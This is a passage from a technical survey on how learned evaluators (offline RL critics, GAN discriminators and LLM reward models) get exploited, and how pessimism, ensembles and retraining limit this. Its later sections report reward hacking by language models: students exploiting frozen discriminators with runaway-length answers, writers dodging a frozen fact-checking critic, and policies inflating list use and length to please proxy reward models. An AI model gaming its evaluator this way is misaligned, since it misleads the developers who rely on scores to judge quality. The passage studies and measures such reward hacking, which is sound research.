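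On a walking task with exploratory data, for example, a policy that copied recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic rated highly, scored 99. Another policy, trained with the same type of critic, followed the critic's gradient with a penalty for departing from the data and scored 191.

Park and colleagues also found that policies often fail in unfamiliar states. When they let six offline-trained agents continue learning in the simulator, the agents' actions improved in the states the agents reached themselves, but often not in the recorded states. Improvement in the states they reached predicted performance best. For the same reason, varied data from a noisy expert were often more useful than cleaner data from a better one.

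One of their remedies raised scores on many tasks, despite the optimizer's curse, by shifting each action further along the critic's slope while the robot was running. This does not show that containing overestimation is unnecessary, because their methods already contain it. All three ways of training the critic avoid evaluating the actor's own actions, so a false value cannot spread through the targets, and the policies stay close to the data. The study therefore identifies the problems that remain after overestimation has been contained.

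Some researchers still treat overestimation as the central problem. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) compute the critic's targets with an action shifted slightly to raise its lower confidence bound. They reduce the shift to zero over training, arguing that a better policy needs less pessimism. They report that this improves two existing offline methods.

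Overestimation can also return after training. Wang and colleagues consider agents that generate many candidate actions and take the one with the highest value. As in best-of-N sampling, more candidates make it more likely that the chosen action is overrated. Their method scores each candidate by a lower confidence bound plus a term for how typical the action is of the data, compared with the other candidates. This let them use up to about a thousand candidates, but the method did not get the best score on every dataset. On HalfCheetah's medium dataset it scored 54.4, compared with 67.7 for EDAC in their table.

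Too much pessimism hurts performance even when nothing goes visibly wrong. As CQL's $\alpha$ grows, the learner comes to imitate the dataset, so mediocre data produces a mediocre policy. In the AntMaze experiments, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that leaving out the CQL-style penalty worked better than making it too strong, except when there was only one critic.

Bootstrapping compounds this pessimism, but longer targets can limit the effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reduction of 0.5 per backup accumulates to 50. A target that uses five recorded rewards before it bootstraps applies the reduction only once every five steps, so the total is about 10. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines CQL's penalty with multi-step targets. The recorded rewards come from the policy that collected the data, so they also pull the estimates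 towards that policy's values. Kim and Oh report that the method reduces excessive pessimism and consistently outperforms single-step methods on D4RL.

They also present it as useful for agents that continue learning online, where values that are too low can cause a different problem. Suppose an agent starts with action A, which is worth 100 but estimated at 60, and occasionally tries action B, which is worth 80. New outcomes raise both estimates, but at different speeds. If B's estimate reaches 80 while A's is still at 70, the agent switches to the worse action and then has little reason to return to A. If the initial values had been accurate, trying B would not have made the agent switch.

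## Generators and the errors of their discriminators

Unlike an offline critic, a GAN's discriminator receives corrections throughout training, because it trains on the generator's latest images with correct labels. GANs therefore show the effect of repeatedly correcting a learned evaluator instead of lowering its scores.

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) described a GAN as an actor-critic method for an artificial task. The actor draws an image, the environment randomly shows either that image or a real one, and the reward is 1 if the image shown is real and 0 otherwise. The generator is the actor, and the discriminator is the critic, which predicts the reward from the image shown.

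In this task, nothing the actor draws can change the reward. The critic cannot learn this from examples, so it learns which features predict a reward, such as sharp edges. The actor then draws sharper edges, which makes them a worse predictor, and the critic soon assigns them a lower value. Pfau and Vinyals attribute the contest between the two networks to this cycle.

### Errors within the generator's reach

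A generator follows the gradient of its discriminator's score, just as an actor follows the gradient of its critic's. This gradient combines the slope of the correct score with the slope of the discriminator's error, so the generator moves towards images that the discriminator wrongly scores as real. *Adversarial symmetric GANs* (2019) points out that the same gradient is used to craft *adversarial examples*, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but in a way that makes a network give the wrong answer.

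Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, tested whether a generator can produce images that cause such errors. They took generated images that the discriminator recognized as fake and looked for nearly identical images from the same generator that the discriminator scored as real. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, they tested several types of GAN and found such matches for a large and fluctuating share of the images. This shows that the generator can produce images that fool the discriminator, but not that training led it to them.

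Their remedy shifts every training image slightly, in the direction that makes its score more typical of the other class, before the discriminator learns from it. This lowered the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) by 10.5% to 13.2% on three datasets. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. For most real images, the shift has about the same effect as a penalty on the squared slope of the discriminator's score. The method is therefore a form of regularization, like the techniques that improved critics in simulated control, and it may help for reasons other than leaving the generator fewer errors to exploit.

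### Exploiting an error produces the data that correct it

If a discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated images, its best possible score for an image $x$ is

$$D^{\star}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

where the two terms are the frequencies of that image among real and generated ones. Suppose portraits with a certain smudge make up 1% of the real photographs and 4% of the generated ones. The correct score is 0.2, but the discriminator gives them 0.6. The generator then produces more of them, until they make up 19% of its output. The discriminator now receives nearly five times as many examples of its mistake, all with the label "generated".

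The correct score has also fallen, from 0.2 to 0.05, because the discriminator's correct score for any type of image falls as the generator produces more of that type. This applies even to realistic images, since the score measures relative frequency rather than quality. An online critic also gets new evidence about overrated actions, but an action's true value doesn't change when the actor chooses it more often.

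The error can do damage before it is corrected. *The Benefits of Pairwise Discriminators for Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that an imperfect discriminator can push a generator away from the real data even after the generator has matched them exactly. It illustrates this using a generator with a single output $x$ and a discriminator with a single parameter $\psi$.

In a simple version of this problem, all the real data are at 0 and the discriminator's score is $\psi x$. Suppose the generator is already at 0, but the discriminator's slope $\psi$ is wrongly 1. If both follow their gradients in steps of 0.1, the generator moves away from 0 and the slope gradually falls. The slope reaches zero after about 16 steps, when the generator is at 1.08. The slope then becomes negative and the generator moves back, but the slope is about $-1.17$ by the time the generator returns to 0, so the generator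 overshoots. Each swing is larger than the last. The paper proposes discriminators that compare pairs of samples, with training objectives that keep a generator in place once it matches the data, whatever the state of the discriminator.

New errors can also replace the old ones. According to *Rob-GAN* (2018), a discriminator can learn to recognize one adversarial pattern, but the generator easily finds another. Retraining the discriminator therefore limits how long the generator can exploit any one error, but it does not eliminate errors.

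### The harshest of several discriminators

The closest equivalent of taking the lower of two critics is to train several discriminators and give the generator the harshest verdict. Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016), in *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, compared this with softer ways of combining them. They call the framework GMAN. Let $V_i$ be the usual GAN objective for discriminator $i$, which is higher when that discriminator separates real images from generated ones more successfully. The generator minimizes

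$$\sum_i w_i V_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda V_j}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the plain average. As $\lambda$ grows, the harshest discriminator gets more weight, and in the limit it gets all the weight. In GMAN\*, a variant, the generator adjusts $\lambda$ and receives a small bonus for a higher value.

In theory, the harshest discriminator should give the most accurate objective. The original proof that GANs work assumes the best possible discriminator, and any weaker one gives a lower $V$, which makes the generator look better than it is. Apart from sampling error, the highest $V_i$ from several discriminators is the closest to the ideal value and cannot exceed it. The minimum of two critics' estimates has no such limit and often falls below the true value.

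Durugkar and colleagues scored the generators by testing each one against its rivals' discriminators. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the results were:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| GMAN\*, with adjustable $\lambda$ | 0.184 |
| Several discriminators, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.067 |
| Single discriminator, original objective | 0.030 |
| Several discriminators, plain average | 0.005 |
| Several discriminators, harshest only | −0.091 |
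| Single discriminator, modified objective | −0.213 |

Training the generator against only the harshest of several discriminators did worse than training it against a single discriminator with the same objective. It did slightly worse than using the plain average, with a difference of 0.013 in their direct comparison and a standard deviation of 0.015. On CIFAR-10, the plain average had the highest score with both two and five discriminators, but those comparisons left out the harshest-only version. These results don't support this form of pessimism in GANs, but they also don't establish that it does much harm.

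GMAN\* won on MNIST by changing its approach during training. The generator first lowered $\lambda$, which made the task easier, and later raised it.

Durugkar and colleagues argue that a much stronger discriminator can hold a generator back, partly because the gradient vanishes. The original objective contains $\log(1-D)$ for each generated image, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is real. The gradient that passes back through the discriminator's output is proportional to $D$. If one discriminator gives an image 0.001 and another gives it 0.4, using only the harsher one scales the gradient by 0.001, while averaging the two scales it by about 0.2. Averaging therefore gives the generator a useful gradient unless every discriminator is confident that the image is fake.

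The other reason is that rejection carries little information. If the discriminator rejects everything, the generator learns which images to make less often but not which to make instead. The probability it removes from one kind of bad image may move to another. The modified objective, $-\log D$, keeps the gradient from vanishing when $D$ is small, but it came last on MNIST, so a larger gradient is not enough.

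Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Chakrabarti (2017), in *Stabilizing GAN Training with Multiple Random Projections*, used many weak discriminators instead of one. Each receives a different random low-dimensional summary of the image, so none has enough information to reject nearly every generated image. The generator still has to produce images whose summaries all look realistic. They report better images than with one discriminator.

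A pessimistic critic does not have quite the same problem, because lowering all its values equally leaves their slopes unchanged, whereas a discriminator outputs a probability, whose slope flattens as it approaches zero. GMAN also picks the harshest discriminator by its average over a batch of images, while TD3 takes the minimum separately for each action. GMAN therefore lowers the scores of all images in a batch without singling out the uncertain ones, which makes it an imperfect test of pessimism.

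### Mode collapse is a different failure

A generator trained on handwritten digits might draw only the digit 1. This loss of variety is called *mode collapse*, and it can happen even when every image is a convincing 1. Exploiting an error in the discriminator is a different problem, in which an individual image is unrealistic but gets a high score. A generator can have either problem without the other, and lowering the scores of uncertain images would not bring back the missing digits. Pfau and Vinyals describe a more direct remedy for mode collapse, in which the discriminator evaluates whole batches of images at once and can therefore detect a lack of variety.

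*Dropout-GAN* (Mordido, Yang and Meinel, 2018) also targets mode collapse. It trains several discriminators but, in every batch, withholds each one's feedback from the generator with a fixed probability. If this would remove all of them, it keeps one at random. Discriminators continue to learn even when their feedback is withheld. The generator therefore cannot tailor its images to a fixed set of discriminators.

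On CIFAR-10, the best FID was 104.2 with one discriminator, 99.9 with ten that always gave feedback, and 88.6 with ten that each gave feedback half the time. Adding discriminators alone did not always help. On MNIST, FID was worse with two that always gave feedback (24.9) than with one (21.7). FID is sensitive to both realism and variety, so a poor score could reflect a lack of either. By a second measure, larger sets of discriminators also led to more varied images.

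With five discriminators, Dropout-GAN was hardly better than GMAN on another standard measure of image quality, scoring 6.05 against 6.00 with standard deviations of more than 0.1. Dropout-GAN is evidence for varying the discriminators, but it does not test pessimism, because its generator trains on the sum of the remaining discriminators' losses and never on the harshest discriminator's loss alone.

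### Discriminators that memorize small datasets

Retraining gives a discriminator an endless supply of generated images, but the supply of real ones is usually fixed. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained a leading image generator on subsets of a large collection of faces. Every run began the same way and improved for a while, but then the FID started to rise, and it rose earlier with smaller subsets.

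The discriminator's scores for real and generated images had drifted apart while the generator was getting worse. Karras and colleagues also tested the discriminator on real photographs it had not trained on, and it scored them more and more like generated images. It had memorized the training photographs instead of learning what faces look like. Its gradient came to depend on only a few features, which left the generator free to produce nonsensical images.

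They measured the overfitting by comparing average scores on three sets of images:

$$r_v = \frac{\bar D_{\text{train}} - \bar D_{\text{held out}}}{\bar D_{\text{train}} - \bar D_{\text{generated}}}.$$

If the discriminator's average scores are 3 for training photographs, −1 for held-out photographs and −2 for generated images, $r_v$ is 0.8. A value of 0 means that the discriminator scores training and held-out photographs the same on average, and a value of 1 means that it scores held-out photographs as if they were generated.

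This error makes the discriminator score good images too low, so making it more pessimistic would not help. Karras and colleagues randomly alter the images before they reach the discriminator, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. They alter both real and generated images, and do so when training the generator as well as the discriminator. As long as enough images are left unaltered, the generator learns to produce normal ones. If every image were rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees, upright and upside-down faces would be equally common after the rotation, and the generator could not learn from the discriminator which way up a face should be.

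The program raises the probability of an alteration when the discriminator shows signs of overfitting and lowers it otherwise. It normally detects overfitting from the share of training photographs with positive scores, which avoids giving up scarce photographs for the held-out set. With this method, a few thousand photographs were often enough to match earlier results that had required ten times as many. With 140,000 images, however, every type of alteration made the results worse. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, contrasts the method with an earlier one that altered images only while training the discriminator, so the alterations could appear in the generator's output.

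### A pessimistic critic that becomes a discriminator

An offline method called *adversarially trained actor critic*, or ATAC, connects pessimism directly to GANs. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic $f$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(f),$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the critic's value for the actor's choice, $a$ is the recorded action and $\mathcal{E}$ is the squared Bellman error. The first term has the same form as the penalty and credit in Conservative Q-Learning. It makes the actor look as bad as possible compared with the recorded behaviour, while the second term keeps the critic consistent with the recorded rewards. The actor maximizes the first term. Cheng and colleagues call this *relative pessimism*.

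Suppose there is a single choice between A, B and C, and values must lie between 0 and 20. The recorded policy chose A half the time and received 10, and chose C half the time and received 20, so it averaged 15. With a large $\beta$, the critic has to value A at 10 and C at 20, but it can value B at 0 because the data contain no examples of B. The critic then predicts that an actor that always chooses C will do 5 better than the recorded policy, and that one that always chooses B will do 15 worse.

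With $\beta = 0$, the Bellman term disappears and the recorded rewards no longer matter. If the actor always chooses C, the critic can value C at 0 and A at 20, which makes the actor score 10 lower on average than the data. The critic can do something similar for any departure from the recorded mixture, so the actor does best by imitating the data and choosing A and C half the time each. The critic is now a discriminator that tries to score recorded actions above the actor's. Cheng and colleagues compare this case to a *Wasserstein GAN*, whose discriminator gives an unrestricted score instead of a probability but has a limited slope.

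ATAC's best policy is also provably at least as good as the recorded one for every $\beta \ge 0$, given unlimited data and suitable models. The actor's true value function has no Bellman error, and the critic's loss cannot exceed the loss of that function, so the predicted advantage is never larger than the real one, after scaling. Copying the recorded policy gives a predicted advantage of zero, so a policy with the highest predicted advantage cannot be worse than the recorded one. With limited data, the guarantee weakens if $\beta$ is too large.

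On the D4RL benchmark, ATAC scored higher than CQL on Walker2d's medium dataset (89.6 to 74.5) and Hopper's mixed dataset (102.5 to 48.6), but much lower on HalfCheetah's random dataset (3.9 to 35.4). Cheng and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, which a strictly offline learner could not do. They found that the method usually improved on the recorded policy over a wide range of $\beta$, as the theorem predicts.

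ATAC uses the lower of two critics' values in its training targets, but its actor follows only one critic. Giving the actor the lower value as well caused instability at small values of $\beta$, where the method most resembles a GAN, because the actor's objective oscillated between the two critics.

### Frozen and retrained judges of text

Developers often train a reward model only on answers from the original language model, then keep it fixed while they train the language model against it. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, which keeps training on the generator's new outputs, the reward model gets no labels for the new kinds of answer that the language model learns to produce, so its errors on them go uncorrected.

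Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained smaller "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using only its written answers. A discriminator learned to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt, and the student then learned to write answers that scored higher. In one version, they trained the discriminator on the initial student's answers and then froze it. After about 300 steps, that student was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word pieces) that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they kept retraining the discriminator, they found no sign of such exploitation over thousands of steps. The test might have missed subtler errors, which are harder to notice than runaway length.

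*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) compares frozen and retrained critics on factual accuracy. A language model writes a short biography, a second model, the critic, picks out a claim that is probably wrong, and an external program checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. This critic chooses what to check, unlike the critics in reinforcement learning, which estimate values.

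These are the average results for eight-sentence biographies of people who were not in the training set:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Retrained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Random verdicts from the checker | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The frozen critic led to slightly higher precision, but *RLAC* attributes this to the writer stating fewer facts. With the retrained critic, the writer stated 3.8 more correct facts and 1.1 more wrong ones per biography. A reader who considers one wrong fact worse than four missing ones would prefer the biographies from the frozen critic.

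The critics' success rates are clearer evidence of exploitation. By the 16th round of training, about 81% of the facts the frozen critic picked out as likely errors were correct, compared with about 60% for the retrained critic. The writer had learned to avoid the kinds of error the frozen critic looked for.

A similar change occurred when the critic proposed tests for computer programs. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the retrained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the programs was small. Their success rate on a standard coding benchmark rose from 91.5% before training to 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the retrained one.

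### Forgetting, flat scores and false labels

If the student stops making a certain mistake, examples of it disappear from the discriminator's training data, and the retrained discriminator may no longer penalize the mistake when it returns. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) therefore drew half of each discriminator batch from a store of the student's recent answers, each paired with the teacher's answer. The student still trained only on new answers.

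This raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over the method of Ye and colleagues, with two student models and three language models as graders. The new method scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, grader and test set, although the tests were not independent. In one run, it also reduced the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance on new answers from six to one.

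Old examples introduce a bias, however. Ma and colleagues proved that the best discriminator scores an answer by the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the teacher divided by its probability in the discriminator's student data. Suppose the teacher and the student both give answers of type A 80% of the time and type B 20% of the time. The two types should get equal scores. If half the student data come from an older version of the student that gave each type 50% of the time, A makes up only 65% of the data and scores 0.77 higher than B. The student would then learn to produce too much of A. This may be why Pfau and Vinyals could not get a GAN to reproduce even simple distributions when they stored old images. Ma and colleagues limit the bias by keeping only recent answers.

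Retraining can also make the scores less useful for learning. The GRPO algorithm in these experiments compares several of the student's answers with each other, but the discriminator only has to score the teacher's answer above them. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that, for a given average score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points above each of two student answers, the average loss is 0.13. If it scores 1 point above one and 3 above the other, the average loss is 0.18, even though these scores could help the student learn which answer was better. When the student's answers have very similar scores, noise can easily change their ranking.

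The labels must also measure what the developers want. When the RLAC researchers replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. In distillation, the labels correctly identify the teacher's answers, but a discriminator that learns from them rewards answers that resemble the teacher's, including its mistakes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and its retrained evaluator can settle into a form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

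## Reward models tested against a stronger judge

To find the point at which a language model starts to exploit its reward model, researchers have to check the quality of a huge number of answers. Human ratings are too expensive for this, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. Their design has four steps:

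1. The large reward model, or *gold* model, scores pairs of answers and labels the higher-scoring one as better.
2. A smaller reward model, the *proxy*, learns from these labels.
3. The researchers optimize a language model's answers against the proxy, using best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.
4. The gold model scores the resulting answers. These scores play no part in the optimization.

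The gold score counts as the true quality. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the language model usually had 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the original model's answers averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34.

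### A score that rises and then falls

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. This is *overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-N sampling, it depends only on the number of drafts:

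$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

One formula fitted the gold scores for best-of-N, and another fitted those for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

$R$ is the average gold score. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much the gold score gains from optimization at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. Both constants depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after tests with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts.

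The slope of the best-of-N curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to about 150 drafts:

| Number of drafts | 1 | 10 | 150 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | 0 | 1.18 | 2.00 | 3.16 |
| Gold score | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

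Ten drafts achieve more than 80% of the possible gain, and 60,000 drafts do worse than ten. If a better proxy halved $\beta$, the peak would be twice as high, but reaching it would take about 24 million drafts. In practice, anyone using best-of-N with that proxy would run out of computing power before overoptimizing.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. The formula fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, because each training step starts from a model that earlier steps have changed. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold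 score.

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. By the shrinkage formula, an answer that the proxy scores 4 above average has an expected gold score 2 above average. The proxy score is too high, as in the optimizer's curse, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. A fall requires errors that get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to errors of this kind.

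*Direct alignment* methods train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well.

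### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies led to less overoptimization. As proxy size grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, while $\alpha$ hardly changed for reinforcement learning. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Adding new comparisons beyond that helped. Training once on 8,000 comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

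Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the number of drafts, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This peak grew with the number of comparisons $M$ approximately as

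$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}.$$

This growth is very slow, with $\sqrt{\log M}$ rising only from 2.5 to 3.6 as $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The optimizer's curse grows slowly with the number of options for the same reason. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers. The best of $2M$ such draws lies no more than about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average.

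The formula fitted better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ in every test. For the smallest proxy, however, it could not be distinguished from growth in proportion to $\log M$. The experiments covered best-of-N and reweighting existing answers, but not training a language model. They also used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

### Five proxies instead of one

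Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the same design to test whether pessimism helps. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

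Suppose four proxies score an answer at 2 and the fifth scores it at 7. The mean is 3, the worst case is 2, and the variance is 4, so the penalized score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 1. A second answer that all five proxies score at 2.5 would rank lower by the mean but higher by both pessimistic rules, the worst case and the penalized score.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The proxies in the main tests had 44 million parameters. Human annotators often disagree, so Coste and colleagues ran the experiment both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels reversed.

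For best-of-N with up to 12,500 drafts, all three rules beat the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract says 70%). Even the mean, which isn't pessimistic, beat it, so much of the benefit came from having several proxies rather than from pessimism. But with noisy labels, selecting by the mean still led to overoptimization, while selecting by either pessimistic rule did not.

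With PPO, pessimism reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL divergence penalty with a weight of only 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the final gold score. With a single proxy, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the score considerably.

Training several full reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a version that needs less, in which three separate final layers share the rest of one network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score under ordinary PPO again rose and then fell, and the shared network reduced this overoptimization.

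### Mistakes that every member makes

An ensemble's success depends on how much its members differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied this directly in *Helping or Herding?*, using real human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. A reward model is usually *pretrained* on general text, then *fine-tuned* on preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times, which produced 25 reward models per size for each task.

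All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Models with the same pretraining seed were more alike, and each tended to overrate the answers that the other chose.

One task was to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model compared the summaries chosen by best-of-N with summaries from the unoptimized language model. With the largest proxies, the chosen summaries won this often:

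| Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Pessimism added little. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually matched or nearly matched the best rule, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training score rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds.

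Even in those ensembles, the members shared errors. On a task that rewarded helpful answers, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% after training. This happened with three of the five members and with the ensemble itself. Training on the summarization task doubled the length of the summaries. Rewarding factual accuracy made summaries shorter and left them with fewer numbers.

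An example shows how reward models can share such a mistake. Suppose each of the first two items in a list improves an answer by 1 point, and further items add nothing. Three reward models trained only on short lists learn to value each item at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points respectively. They score a ten-item list at 9, 10 and 11, although it is worth 2. The minimum is still 7 points too high, and subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives 9.2, hardly better. The models' disagreement increases slightly with the length of the list, but their shared error grows much faster.

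No better formula for measuring disagreement can solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved it with a short argument. Write each judge's score as the true quality $q$ plus that judge's error $e_j$. For any quantity $h$ that varies from answer to answer,

$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

The scores would therefore be the same if the true quality were $q + h$ instead of $q$ and every judge's error were lower by $h$. If three judges all score an answer at 8, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth 3, with each judge scoring it 5 points too high. The disagreement is zero in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need either information from outside the ensemble, such as a human rating or a fact check, or an assumption about the errors.

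Correlated errors also limit the value of adding judges. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

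The estimate may be too low, because the gold model used as the standard is itself a learned judge. When it is wrong about an answer, all four judges appear to be wrong in the same direction, which can make the ensemble look less varied than it is. If the four judges and the gold model all had independent errors of equal size, the four would appear to be worth only 1.6 independent judges.

Another way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to train them on different data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) split the comparisons into separate parts and trained one language model on each, using a pessimistic version of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a widely used direct alignment method. The combined model bases each answer's probability on the lowest one any member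 gives it. If one member gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the minimums are 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If we ignore a correction factor in the full method, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives final probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

Barla and colleagues proved that, with a finite table of prompts and answers, this method only needs the data to cover one good policy, like the pessimistic methods for offline learning. It also improved on ordinary DPO with language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. But Coste and colleagues gave every ensemble member all the data, because reward models trained on less data were less accurate. Training members on separate data also leaves some shared causes of error, since all the members start from the same language model and the labels may share a bias.

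### Repeated rounds of retraining

New labels can correct a shared error if they cover the answers that exploit it. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit of retraining the proxy repeatedly on the language model's latest answers. Suppose the total distance $d$ consists of $k$ equal rounds, each with a new proxy that has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each round then adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$ to the gold score, and the total is

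$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. The formula cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the benefit would then grow without limit.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. Their models were small. The language model had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the gold model labelled new pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy and used PPO to optimize the language model against it.

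In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained with every variant.

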